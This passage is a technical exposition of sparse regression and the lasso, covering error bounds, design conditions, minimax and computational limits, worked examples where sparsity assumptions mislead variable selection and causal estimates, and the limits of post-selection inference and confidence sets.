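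Suppose we have 500 observations of 10,000 variables, of which 10 matter, and σ = 1. Then σ² s log(p)/n is 10 × 9.21/500, or about 0.18. When n is at least p and the variables are uncorrelated, ordinary least squares has an expected squared error of σ² p/n, which would be 20 here. Least squares has no unique solution with so few observations, so 20 isn't the error of any actual method, but it shows how far we are from having enough data without sparsity. We would need about 54,000 observations to bring p/n down to 0.18. The number of variables also matters little under sparsity. With a million variables instead of 10,000, the bound would be only 50% larger.

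The constants weaken this conclusion. With the factor of 48, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 8.8, even if γ = 1. If the ten true coefficients are each 1 or −1, setting every coefficient to zero without looking at the data gives a squared error of 10. Guaranteeing an error of 0.18 would take 24,000 observations. The lasso may do better than the guarantee with 500, since the proof uses several loose inequalities. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error changes with s, p and n than for predicting its size in a particular study.

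### Where the proof uses sparsity

Let Δ be the difference between the lasso's coefficients and the true ones. The true coefficients are within the budget, so the lasso's answer must fit the data at least as well as they do. Writing this out and rearranging gives

(1/n)‖XΔ‖² ≤ (2/n) Δ · Xᵀw.

In other words, the lasso's error Δ is limited by how much it helps the lasso fit the noise. The right-hand side is at most twice the sum of the absolute values of Δ's entries, multiplied by the largest average product of the noise with any single variable. For one variable, this average is typically of size σ/√n. The largest of p such averages stays below σ√(3 log(p)/n) with probability at least 1 − 2/√p, which is where the log p in the theorem comes from.

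The true coefficients are all zero outside S, so if the lasso estimate has nonzero coefficients there, the sum of its absolute coefficients inside S must fall by at least as much to keep the total within the limit. The absolute entries of Δ outside S therefore add up to no more than those inside. By the sparsity assumption, S has at most s members, so all the absolute entries of Δ add up to at most 2√s‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

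This also means that Δ is one of the vectors that the design condition covers, so γ‖Δ‖² ≤ (1/n)‖XΔ‖². Combining the steps gives

γ‖Δ‖² ≤ 4√s ‖Δ‖ σ√(3 log(p)/n).

Dividing by γ‖Δ‖ and squaring gives the theorem.

If the true coefficient vector is dense, S contains every variable, and two steps fail. The factor s becomes p, and the design condition has to hold for every v. That is impossible when p is larger than n, because some non-zero v then has Xv = 0.

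### Does the design condition hold in practice?

Tibshirani and Wasserman think the restricted eigenvalue condition is unlikely to hold in any real problem, and that nobody can check it. But Raskutti and colleagues show that it holds with high probability if the rows of X are independent draws from a multivariate normal distribution and n exceeds a constant times s log p. The variables may be correlated, as long as no combination of a few of them nearly cancels out in the population. In Wainwright's example, every pair of variables has the same correlation, such as 0.5. This violates older conditions that required the columns of X to be nearly uncorrelated, but it satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition if there are enough observations.

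So moderate correlation is no obstacle in itself, but near-duplicates are. Suppose that two columns of X are identical and only the first has an effect. Moving the effect to the second column changes no prediction, so no method can tell from the data which of the two matters. Large tables often contain variables that almost duplicate each other, which gives some support to Tibshirani and Wasserman's pessimism. The result for normal data also replaces an assumption about the table with one about the population it came from, and the user may find that just as hard to check. (Selecting exactly the right variables requires a still stricter condition.)

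Duplicate columns do much less harm to prediction, because either one predicts equally well. If we need only predictions, the design condition comes more from a limitation of the lasso than from a lack of information in the data.

### When the experimenter chooses the measurements

Compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements, is the favourable case because the experimenter chooses X. The unknown β* might be the coefficients of an image in a suitable set of building blocks, with each measurement a weighted sum of those coefficients. The experimenter can draw the weights at random from a normal distribution, and X is then very unlikely to have near-duplicate columns.

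Without noise, the method finds the coefficient vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the measurements exactly. According to Wainwright, it recovers every β* whose non-zero coefficients lie in S if and only if every non-zero v with Xv = 0 has entries whose absolute values add up to more outside S than inside. Random weights satisfy this condition with high probability once n exceeds a constant times s log(p/s). For 10 non-zero coefficients out of 10,000, s log(p/s) is about 69.

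The statisticians David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out how abruptly exact recovery begins to fail as the number of non-zero coefficients rises. If the numbers of measurements, coefficients and non-zero coefficients grow in fixed proportions, and the measurement weights are random and normal, the probability of exact recovery tends to 1 below a boundary and to 0 above it. By their formula, the boundary for 500 measurements of 10,000 coefficients lies near 77 non-zero coefficients. An image with 50 would almost always be recovered exactly, and one with 110 almost never.

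The experimenter can make the design condition hold but can't make the image sparse. If the image has thousands of sizeable coefficients in the chosen building blocks, taking the 500 measurements at random doesn't help, and the method still returns some image that fits them all.

### The best possible rate

Could a cleverer method than the lasso do much better under the same assumptions? The minimax rate answers this. It is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve, however long it takes to compute. For suitable designs, Raskutti and colleagues show that the minimax squared estimation error under exact sparsity is of order

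σ² s log(p/s)/n.

This is about 0.14 in our example, compared with 0.18 for the lasso's rate. When few variables matter, the two rates differ only by a constant factor, so under a good design condition no method's error can scale much better than the lasso's.

In the formula, s log(p/s) is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible subsets, which is 77 in our example, and dividing by n gives 0.15. The guarantee for finite classes of yes/no rules had the same form, allowing an error of about the logarithm of the number of rules divided by the number of examples. Both guarantees allow more error when the learner has to use the data to choose among more candidates.

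Under approximate sparsity the rate is R(σ² log(p)/n)^(1 − q/2). Raskutti and colleagues explain it as the rate for estimating only the largest coefficients and ignoring the rest. With q = 1, R = 1.65 and the same n, p and σ as before, this means estimating about 12 coefficients, and the rate is about 0.22. The theory therefore still applies when the small coefficients aren't exactly zero, provided they are small enough together.

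### What fast algorithms cannot do

The lasso is much faster than best-subset search, but it needs a condition on the design to predict as well. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) shows that part of this gap remains for every polynomial-time method that returns at most s non-zero coefficients. The result assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a somewhat stronger version of the claim that P differs from NP. Best-subset search predicts well for any design, but it takes too long to run.

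For suitably large problems and any sufficiently small γ, they construct a table X with restricted eigenvalue constant close to γ. On this table, every such method has a prediction error, for some sparse β*, of at least order

σ² s^(1 − δ) log(p)/(γ² n),

where δ can be as close to 0 as we like. Best-subset search achieves order σ² s log(p)/n on the same table. If γ = 0.01, the factor 1/γ² is 10,000. (In a later paper they restate the factor as 1/γ, but in either form it grows without limit as γ approaches 0.)

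The proof turns a known hard problem into a regression. The problem is to cover a set of 3s elements by choosing s subsets from a given list of its three-element subsets. Each variable in the regression represents one subset, so a method that predicted well with only s variables would reveal a cover.

This argument depends on the method's answer being sparse. In *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models?* (2015), Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan point out that the lasso can avoid the bound by returning more than s non-zero coefficients. Even without a design condition, its prediction error is at most of order σR√(log(p)/n), where R is now a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients. If γ shrinks like 1/n², this error goes to zero as n grows, while the lower bound for methods with sparse answers goes to infinity. Keeping only the lasso's s largest coefficients can therefore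 make its predictions much worse, even though the true model has only s non-zero coefficients.

The 2015 paper also contains a weaker limit that does cover dense answers. It applies to methods that add a separate penalty on each coefficient to the squared error, such as the lasso and ridge regression. For some designs, the worst-case prediction error of all these methods is at least a constant times σ/√n, whatever the strength of the penalty. Halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes four times as much data, whereas halving the error of best-subset search takes only twice as much. If the penalty isn't convex, the result concerns solutions that are only locally best, but Zhang and colleagues show that common downhill algorithms started at random typically end in a bad one.

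*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), describes a related obstacle. In some sparse regression problems, the coefficient vectors that fit well form separate clusters, and an algorithm with a random start usually begins near the wrong one. To reach the true coefficients, it would have to pass through vectors that fit badly, which gradient descent avoids. The review notes that this is evidence only against algorithms that search a particular cost function step by step, and that another cost function may be easier to search.

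The lasso sometimes does badly where another fast method does well. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (Pathak and Ma, 2024) gives an example with as many observations as variables, where the variables are uncorrelated but half have a much larger scale than the rest. A penalty strong enough to suppress the noise in the large-scale variables also removes real effects in the small-scale ones. The lasso's worst-case estimation error therefore stays above a fixed constant as n grows, even with the best λ chosen using knowledge of the true coefficients. Soft thresholding of the ordinary least-squares coefficients is just as quick to compute, and its error falls to zero roughly like log(n)/√n. Many users rescale their variables to equal size before running the lasso, which would avoid this particular failure.

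## What does a learner return when the assumption is false?

A learner that assumes sparsity returns a short list of variables whether or not the assumption is true, so a short list is not evidence that few variables matter. Sparsity may be false, or it may be true while another assumption behind the learner's guarantee fails, such as the one about correlations between variables. Testing on held-out data detects only some of these errors.

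### A rule that uses all 20 features

Suppose we use the brute-force learner for three features out of 20, but the label is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the 20 features is present. This rule is called the parity of the features. Suppose also that all 1,048,576 inputs are equally likely. If we know three of the features, the number present among the other 17 is still as likely to be odd as even, so the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Every rule that uses only three features therefore has a risk of exactly one half, as does any rule that leaves out even one feature.

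On 344 examples, the learner still finds a rule that looks better than chance. Any one triple divides the examples into eight groups of about 43, and the learner predicts the majority label in each group. Among 43 coin tosses, the majority exceeds an even split by about 2.6 on average. Over eight groups, this reduces the expected number of mistakes from 172 to about 151, so a typical triple has a training error of about 44%. The learner then picks the best of 1,140 triples, which by a normal approximation makes about 131 mistakes, or 38%. A single rule fixed in advance would do that well on coin-toss labels less than once in 100,000 samples, but the learner had 291,840 rules to choose from.

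The learner returns a table of eight predictions based on three features, say 2, 11 and 16, although all 20 features matter equally. Someone who assumed that the problem was realizable can reject the table at once, because a true rule inside the class would have made no mistakes. But most users expect some noise in their labels, and they could take the 38% training error as a sign of a real but noisy pattern. A held-out test corrects this, because on 1,000 fresh examples the rule's error will lie between 45% and 55% with at least 99% probability. More training data would also help, since with 10,000 examples even the best triple of features would have a training error of about 48%.

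The held-out test shows that the rule is worthless, but not that a perfect rule exists. A learner limited to three features cannot distinguish parity from random labels. A learner whose class contains the parity of every subset of the 20 features would find the true rule easily. That class has 1,048,576 rules, so the formula for finite classes requires 370 examples, only 26 more than before. Any two of these parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a rule with a risk below 5% must be the true rule.

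### A thousand small effects

Suppose a linear regression has 1,000 observations, a noise variance of 1, and 1,000 variables that each have a true coefficient of 0.05. An experimenter has set the variables' values so that the variables are exactly uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The lasso then reduces to soft thresholding of the least-squares coefficients, each of which equals 0.05 plus an error with a standard deviation of about 0.032.

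A usual choice for the threshold is σ√(2 log(p)/n), which is 0.118 here. If all the true coefficients were zero, the lasso would select nothing in about four samples out of five. But it also selects a variable with a coefficient of 0.05 only if the error adds at least 0.068, or 2.14 standard deviations. This happens with a probability of 1.6%, so the lasso keeps about 16 of the 1,000 variables.

All 16 variables in the output matter, but 984 equally important ones are missing, so a reader would probably conclude wrongly that the outcome has only 16 causes. A second sample of the same size gives another list of about 16, and in three out of four such pairs of samples the two lists have no variable in common. The list would also grow with more data, to about 290 variables with 4,000 observations and about 900 with 10,000.

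The sizes of the coefficients are also wrong. A variable is selected only if noise inflates its estimate past the threshold, so the least-squares coefficients of the selected variables average 0.129, more than twice the true value. Soft thresholding then subtracts 0.118, which leaves about 0.011, less than a quarter of the true value.

Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, give exact formulas for the expected squared error of soft thresholding and of ridge regression. In this example they lead to the following totals over the 1,000 coefficients:

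| Method | Expected squared estimation error |
|---|---|
| Set every coefficient to zero | 2.50 |
| Soft thresholding at 0.118 | 2.49 |
| Ordinary least squares | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression with the best penalty | 0.71 |

The lasso at this threshold is barely better than ignoring the data, and it is much worse than least squares, which requires no assumption about sparsity. Ridge regression does best because it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, 5/7, which works well when all the true coefficients are equal. The theory of approximate sparsity doesn't help either, because the true coefficients add up to 50. At that total, the rate in the previous section is about 4.2, which is more than the error from setting every coefficient to zero.

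On new cases with uncorrelated variables, the noise adds 1 to each of these errors, so the squared error on held-out data would be about 3.49 for the lasso and 3.50 for a model that always predicts the average outcome. A user could tell from this that the 16 variables predict almost nothing, but not why, because the errors would be the same if only 16 weak variables mattered and the rest of the variation were noise. A user who also fits ridge regression would get a held-out error near 1.71 and learn that the table contains a good deal of information that the lasso missed.

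Much of this failure comes from the threshold. If the user chooses the penalty that predicts best, which is the goal of cross-validation, the threshold falls to about 0.008 and the lasso keeps some 940 variables. Its squared error is then 0.94, slightly lower than that of least squares. The output no longer suggests that few variables matter, but the user gains almost nothing from that assumption.

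Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a method called lava for worlds with a few large effects and many small ones. It writes each coefficient as the sum of two parts, with a ridge penalty on one and a lasso penalty on the other. With the best penalties, its expected error is never higher than that of the lasso or ridge regression, since both are extreme cases of it. But almost every coefficient it returns is non-zero, so it does not produce a short list of variables as the lasso does.

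### A sparse truth with a misleading variable

The lasso can also select the wrong variables when the truth is sparse and data are unlimited. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show this with three variables. X₁ and X₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is

Y = 2X₁ + 3X₂ + noise.

The third variable has no effect of its own, but it overlaps with the other two:

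X₃ = (2/3)X₁ + (2/3)X₂ + (1/3)e,

where e is independent of everything else and also has variance 1. A correct selection would contain X₁ and X₂ only.

Whether the lasso can make this selection depends on what Zhao and Yu call the irrepresentable condition. To check it, we regress each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones by least squares, multiply each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant variable's true effect on the outcome, and add up the results. The absolute value of this sum must be below 1 for every irrelevant variable. For X₃ the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so the condition fails.

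The limit is 1 because of how the lasso balances fit against penalty. The residual is the part of Y that the model leaves unexplained. At the lasso's solution, each selected variable has a covariance of exactly λ with the residual, or −λ if its coefficient is negative. An unselected variable must have a covariance with the residual between −λ and λ, for the same reason that soft thresholding sets only small coefficients to zero.

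Suppose the lasso selected X₁ and X₂, with positive coefficients, and left out X₃. The residual would then have covariance λ with both X₁ and X₂, and covariance (2/3)λ + (2/3)λ = (4/3)λ with X₃, apart from a chance contribution from e that shrinks as the sample grows. This exceeds λ, the largest covariance with the residual that a left-out variable can have, so the lasso has to include X₃.

We can also see this from the penalty alone. One unit of X₃ replaces two thirds of a unit each of X₁ and X₂, so it adds λ to the penalty where they add (4/3)λ. With unlimited data and λ below 2/3, the lasso's coefficients are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ. For λ = 0.1 these are 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, so X₃ appears in the output as a third cause. As the penalty weakens from a high starting value, X₃ is the first variable to enter, because its covariance with Y is 10/3, against 3 for X₂ and 2 for X₁. Zhao and Yu found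 the same in a simulation with 1,000 observations, where X₃ entered first and was never removed.

If the effect of X₁ is −2 instead of 2, the sum becomes −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so the residual has almost no covariance with X₃, and with a suitable λ the lasso leaves X₃ out. The correlations between the three variables are the same in both versions, so a user can't check the condition from the table of variables alone. The condition also depends on which variables have an effect and on the signs of those effects.

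Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of variables, the condition is nearly necessary and sufficient for correct selection. If the sums stay below 1 by a fixed margin, the probability that the lasso selects the right variables, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the data grow. If one of the sums stays at 1 or above, no choice of λ makes that probability approach 1, even one made after seeing the data.

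They also drew random correlation matrices to see how often the condition holds when all true effects are positive. With 32 variables, it held in 83% of the matrices when four variables mattered and in 22% when eight did. With 256 variables, it held in 20% when 32 mattered and in none of 1,000 when 64 did. Real tables may be more or less favourable than these. The lasso can also select irrelevant variables without strong correlations between variables. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) studies tables drawn at random from a normal distribution and finds that irrelevant variables can enter early even when fewer than n/(2 log p) variables matter. For 500 observations of 10,000 variables, that limit is about 27.

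Testing on held-out data would not show that the lasso selected X₃ wrongly. With λ = 0.1, its squared error on new cases is only 0.03 above the noise variance of 1. Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, explain why accurate prediction and wrong selection often occur together. When the irrepresentable condition fails, the lasso's coefficients still converge to the true ones under a weaker design condition. The lasso then selects all the important variables with high probability, and the irrelevant ones it adds have small coefficients. In the example, the coefficient of X₃ is 3λ, which approaches zero as the user lowers λ but is never exactly zero. The list of selected variables is therefore wrong, but someone who also looks at the sizes of the coefficients would be misled less.

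The lasso fails here even though the data contain the answer. With three variables, we could find it by running ordinary least squares and dropping the coefficients close to zero. Zhao and Yu point out that this works when there are few variables and enough data, but not when there are more variables than observations.

### Controls too weak to be selected

Economists often use the lasso to help estimate a single effect, such as the effect of a pension plan on savings. They want to adjust for control variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. If they leave one out, the estimated effect of the treatment includes part of that variable's influence, which is called omitted variable bias.

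The post double lasso, a popular method from 2014, gives each control two chances of selection. It runs a lasso regression of the outcome on the controls, and another of the treatment on the controls. It then regresses the outcome by ordinary least squares on the treatment and every control that either lasso selected. This protects against missing a control that is weakly linked to the outcome but strongly linked to the treatment, though the method can still miss a control that is weakly linked to both.

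Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, simulated this situation under conditions that seem favourable to the lasso. They drew 500 observations with 200 independent controls, of which only five mattered. Each of the five had a coefficient of 1 in both regressions, and the noise in both had variance 1. The treatment had no effect at all. They then changed only how much the controls varied, measured by their standard deviation:

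| Standard deviation of each control | Relevant controls selected | Estimated effect (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | almost always none | slightly biased |
| 0.15 | almost always none | strongly biased |
| 0.3 | some, depending on the sample | biased, with a wider spread |
| 0.5 | almost always all five | approximately unbiased |

When the method selects no controls, it regresses the outcome on the treatment alone. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the five controls contribute a variance of 5 × 0.15² = 0.1125 that the treatment and the outcome share. The treatment's total variance is 1.1125, so the estimate is centred on 0.1125/1.1125, or about 0.10, although the true effect is zero. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.045. It would therefore be statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, in roughly 60% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

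With a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias is only 0.012, which hardly matters with 500 observations. But when Wüthrich and Zhu ran the simulation with 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, the lasso steps again selected none of the five at this standard deviation. The bias was still about 0.012, while the standard deviation of the estimate had fallen to 0.01. A larger sample can make the error more serious, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. The problem goes away only when there is enough data to select the controls, which at this sample size had happened by the time the standard deviation was raised from 0.05 to 0.15.

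Rescaling the variables does not help here, although it does in the failure that Pathak and Ma describe. Dividing a control by its standard deviation multiplies its coefficient by the same number, so the product of the standard deviation and the coefficient does not change, and the lasso's ability to detect the control depends only on that product. Controls that vary very little are common, such as an indicator for a category with few people in it.

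Wüthrich and Zhu emphasize that these results do not contradict the theorems behind the method, which assume that k log(p)/√n is close to zero, where k is the number of relevant controls. In the larger simulation it is 0.41, and in the smaller one about 1.2. Five relevant controls out of 4,000 would ordinarily count as sparse, but apparently that is not sparse enough for this guarantee to be useful at that sample size. A user who doesn't know k cannot calculate k log(p)/√n.

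Held-out data would seem to confirm the false effect. In the simulated world, cases with a higher treatment value have higher outcomes because the same controls raise both. A slope of 0.10 is correct for predicting the outcome from the treatment alone, so it will appear again in a fresh sample. It is wrong only as an estimate of what would happen if someone changed the treatment.

When there are fewer controls than observations, one can simply run ordinary least squares with all the controls. In the smaller simulation this is unbiased, and its confidence intervals are about 30% wider than those of a regression with only the right five controls. Wüthrich and Zhu recommend it as an alternative in such cases, with standard errors suited to many controls. Weakening the lasso's penalty is less dependable, since it nearly removed the bias when the true effect was zero but led to substantial bias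 in some simulations with a non-zero effect.

The problem also appears in real data. Wüthrich and Zhu used a study of test scores with 30,002 children and 78 controls, in which all methods that adjust for the controls agree on the full data. They drew random subsamples and compared the average estimate with the full-sample result. With 1,600 children, the bias was about as large as the standard deviation of the estimate when the penalty was 50% above the recommended level, but there was almost none when the penalty was half the recommended level.

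Sometimes the estimate depends on choices that researchers don't regard as choices. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, re-examined a study of abortion rates and crime in American states, with 576 observations and 294 controls. Some of the columns were redundant, so the researchers had to drop a few, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose which. Ordinary least squares gives the same estimate whichever columns are dropped. The post double lasso's estimate for violent crime ranged from −0.216 to −0.109 across a random sample of these choices. In a study of Black workers' access to semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War, the estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. As in the grue example, a pattern that is sparse in one version of the table may be dense in another, and the lasso may then leave out different information.

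### Good predictions from the wrong variables

In the dense example with 1,000 uncorrelated variables, the lasso gave poor predictions and a misleading list. The results can be quite different in a dense world with strongly correlated variables. In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) study a model in which a few hidden factors drive both the measured variables and the outcome. They have genetics in mind, where the activity of thousands of genes may reflect a handful of shared biological processes.

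Suppose a hidden factor has variance 1, and 1,000 gene measurements each equal the factor plus independent noise of variance 1. The outcome depends only on the factor. The best linear prediction from all the genes puts a coefficient of 1/1,001 on each, so the regression is as dense as possible. It leaves 0.1% of the factor's variance unexplained, but the best linear prediction from any 20 genes leaves only 1/21, or 4.8%. A sparse rule can therefore predict nearly as well as the dense one, because the genes are substitutes for one another. In the uncorrelated example, each variable carried information that no other variable had, so 16 of them could not replace the rest.

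Bratsberg and colleagues prove more generally that their bound on the lasso's prediction error decreases as the number of variables grows, provided that each factor influences a non-vanishing share of the variables and the user chooses a suitable penalty. The number of non-zero true coefficients may grow without limit at the same time, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded. In the example, that sum is 1,000/1,001.

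The list of selected genes then depends largely on chance. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis of one breast cancer dataset, which found several different sets of 70 genes that predicted survival equally well. A researcher who had seen only one of these sets could have tested it on held-out patients and found that it worked. The test would have been valid, but only as a measure of how well the genes predict survival, and the other sets would have passed it too.

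Whether this matters depends on what the list is for. A hospital that wants a cheap test for prognosis can measure any 20 genes in the example and expect good predictions, as long as new patients resemble the old ones. But every such list would mislead a company looking for a drug target, and so would the dense regression, because in this model changing a gene's activity does not change the outcome.

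## Can the data show that the assumption is false?

A held-out test can show that a rule is bad, as in the parity example, but by itself it doesn't show whether the assumption behind the rule is false. *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics* (Wasserman, 2015) argues that prediction needs few assumptions, while inference needs many that can't be checked against the data. Inference here means tasks such as estimating coefficients, finding the relevant variables and stating how uncertain the results are.

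### Distributions that no test can tell apart

Wasserman calls a distribution Q empirically indistinguishable from P if no reliable test based on n observations can determine which of the two produced them. An assumption is fragile if it holds for P but fails for some Q that is empirically indistinguishable from P.

He makes this precise with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. He counts Q as indistinguishable from P if this distance is at most about ε²/(4n), where ε is a small number that limits how well a test can tell them apart. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0000025.

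No test can reliably distinguish P from Q at this distance. If the total variation distance is τ, we can draw observations in pairs, one from P and one from Q, so that the two differ with probability τ. After n draws, the two samples are identical with probability at least 1 − nτ. A test must give the same result on identical samples, so its probability of rejecting P is at most nτ higher when Q is true than when P is true. Here nτ is 0.0025, so a test that wrongly rejects P in 5% of samples detects Q in at most 5.25%.

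Suppose that under P the outcome depends on one variable, with a coefficient of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and that a theorem guarantees that some method selects exactly this variable with probability 99%. Let Q be the same except that a second variable has a coefficient of 0.000006. If the variables are standard normal, Q lies within the limit of 0.0000025. The method still selects only the first variable in at least 98.75% of samples from Q. But the right answer now contains two variables, so the method is right at most 1.25% of the time. We could also make Q dense by spreading the second variable's effect over all the other variables.

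Omitting a coefficient of 0.000006 makes almost no difference to prediction. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing P by Q changes the risk of any rule by at most τ, so a guarantee about risk still holds almost unchanged. Fragility alone is a weak objection, since any claim that a coefficient is exactly zero is fragile. Fragility matters when an undetectable change in the distribution greatly changes the answer.

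For example, suppose P and Q are distributions of an unbounded quantity, and Q gives a probability of 0.0000025 to the value 400,000 but otherwise agrees with P. Q's mean is higher by about 1, yet a sample of 1,000 from Q will almost never contain that value. Wasserman (2011), in *Low Assumptions, High Dimensions*, cites a 1956 theorem of Bahadur and Savage which implies that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution on the real line. To get a useful interval, we have to assume something about extreme values that the sample cannot confirm.

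Some claims can be checked in only one direction. Wasserman describes David Donoho's result that data can, without any assumptions, put a lower limit on the number of peaks in the distribution of a single quantity. Similarly, enough data can show that at least ten variables matter in a linear model, but not that at most ten do, because a model that also gives tiny coefficients to many other variables fits equally well.

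Besides sparsity, Wasserman lists linearity, constant noise variance and design conditions as fragile assumptions. He finds it inconceivable, for example, that the average outcome of a disease is a linear function of the activity of 50,000 genes, and he thinks the linear model cannot be checked in such a case.

### The price of exact zeros

Coefficients about as large as their standard error, or a few times larger, cause more trouble than tiny ones because they are big enough to affect the results but too small to distinguish reliably from zero with the data.

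Suppose we have n measurements of one quantity θ, each with normal noise of variance 1. Their mean has a standard error of 1/√n. A sparse estimator keeps the mean if it is further from zero than some cutoff, and otherwise returns zero. In a classic example named after the statistician Joseph Hodges, the cutoff is n^(−1/4). With 10,000 measurements, the standard error is 0.01 and the cutoff is 0.1. If θ is 0, the estimate is almost certainly exactly right, and if θ is 1, it equals the mean. So the estimator seems to gain accuracy at zero without losing any elsewhere.

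But if θ is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero. Its squared error is then 0.0025, which is 25 times that of the ordinary mean. With a million measurements, the ratio is 250 when θ is half the cutoff.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove that in linear regression with a fixed number of variables, the same weakness affects every estimator that sets the coefficients that are truly zero to zero with a probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The worst-case expected squared error of such an estimator over all possible coefficients, multiplied by the sample size n, grows without limit. For ordinary least squares, the expected squared error multiplied by n stays bounded.

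The main idea of their short proof appears in the case of a single coefficient θ. Suppose θ is s/√n for some fixed number s. This is so close to zero that any event whose probability approaches 0 with more data when θ = 0 also has a probability approaching 0 when θ = s/√n. When θ = 0, the probability that the estimator returns exactly zero approaches 1, so the same must be true when θ = s/√n. The squared error is then s²/n, or s² after multiplying by n. Since s can be any number, the worst case has no upper limit.

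A simulation by Leeb and Pötscher shows the size of the effect in ordinary samples. They tested SCAD, which sets small coefficients to zero but, unlike the lasso, hardly shrinks large ones. Its inventors had tried it on a model with eight variables, three of which mattered, and it did better than least squares. Leeb and Pötscher gave the other five variables small coefficients and varied their size. At the size that was worst for SCAD, its error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and about three times with 960. When they chose a weaker penalty that no longer guaranteed exact zeros as the sample grew, the error stayed at about twice that of least squares.

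Sparse methods can still be a good choice despite the theorem. With more variables than observations, least squares can't be used, and Leeb and Pötscher accept that some shrinkage then usually helps. Someone who has good reason to think that every coefficient is either zero or large can also ignore the worst case. But that reason has to come from outside the data, because the harmful coefficients are the ones that are hard to tell from zero.

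### Error margins after selection

Wasserman uses the one-quantity example to show why it is hard for a user even to estimate how wrong the result of a selection procedure is likely to be. Suppose we know that θ is not negative, and we keep the mean only if it exceeds a cutoff of two standard errors. We want to know the probability that the estimate is no higher than θ.

- If θ is 0, the probability is 97.7%, because the estimate is zero unless the mean exceeds the cutoff.
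- If θ is one standard error, the probability is 84.1%. The estimate is either zero, which is too low, or above the cutoff, which is too high.
- If θ is two standard errors, the probability is 50%.

To report this probability, we would need to know which case applies, but we can estimate θ from the data only to within about two standard errors. More data don't help, because the three values of θ move closer together as fast as the standard error shrinks. An estimate of the probability that converges to 97.7% when θ is zero also converges to 97.7% when θ is one standard error, even though the correct value is then 84.1%.

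Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove that the error distribution cannot be estimated reliably for a large class of procedures that select variables and then estimate coefficients from the same data. For any fixed coefficients, one can easily construct an estimate of the error distribution that becomes accurate as the data grow. But at every sample size there are coefficients for which any such estimate is far off, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, have the same problem. According to *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, so do estimates of the error distribution given the model that the procedure selected.

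Battey and Cox (2022), in *Some Perspectives on Inference in High Dimensions*, recommend reporting every sparse model that is compatible with the data instead of a single one. In principle, the user tests each small set of variables against the data and keeps those that the test does not reject. With thousands of variables there are too many sets to test, so the user first discards variables that show little or no sign of an effect. In the breast cancer data where several sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well, such a report would show readers that they should not treat one list as the answer. The approach still assumes sparsity, but if no small model passes the test, that is evidence against the assumption.

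### How wide must a confidence set be?

The lasso and similar methods can reach a squared estimation error of order s log(p)/n without knowing s, the number of variables that matter. A confidence set that also adapts to s would be useful. Such a set is a region of coefficient vectors, computed from the data, that contains the true vector with, say, 95% probability and is small whenever very few variables matter.

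Nickl and van de Geer (2013), in *Confidence sets in sparse regression*, show that this is possible only up to a point. They assume a known noise variance of 1 and at least as many variables as observations. They also require the set to remain valid for moderately sparse vectors, with at least about √p non-zero coefficients. Its squared width can then be of order

s log(p)/n + 1/√n,

and no method can remove the second term. With 10,000 observations of 10,000 variables, two of which matter, the first term is about 0.002 and the second is 0.01. The user may have a very accurate estimate but cannot show from the data that it is so accurate. When s log(p) is larger than √n, the second term is the smaller one and makes little difference. With 500 observations of 10,000 variables, this is already so when three variables matter.

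The second term arises because many small effects are hard to detect. One way to look for them is to fit the best sparse model and check whether the remaining variation exceeds the known noise variance. With 10,000 observations, an estimate of that variance has a standard error of √(2/n), or about 0.014. If the squares of the missed coefficients add up to much less than this, the check can't distinguish their contribution from chance variation. A narrower confidence set around the sparse estimate would exclude coefficient vectors with such small effects, even though the data do not rule them out. Nickl and van de Geer prove that confidence sets narrower than this limit exist only if we exclude in advance all non-sparse vectors that are too close to sparse ones for any test to tell them apart.

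Larger departures from sparsity are easy to detect if we know the noise variance. In the earlier example with 1,000 coefficients of 0.05, the squares add up to 2.5, and the standard error for 1,000 observations is 0.045. A user who knew that the noise variance was 1 would see that the lasso had missed most of the signal.

Users rarely know the noise variance, though, and without it they can't tell small effects from noise by looking at the remaining variation alone. When there are clearly more observations than variables, ordinary least squares can estimate the noise variance. Kolesár and colleagues tested economic datasets of this kind and rejected sparsity.

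The original construction is hard to compute because it searches over all sparse vectors, but *Implementable confidence sets in high dimensional regression* (2015) gives a version that achieves the same widths in time of order np.

### A condition that takes too long to check

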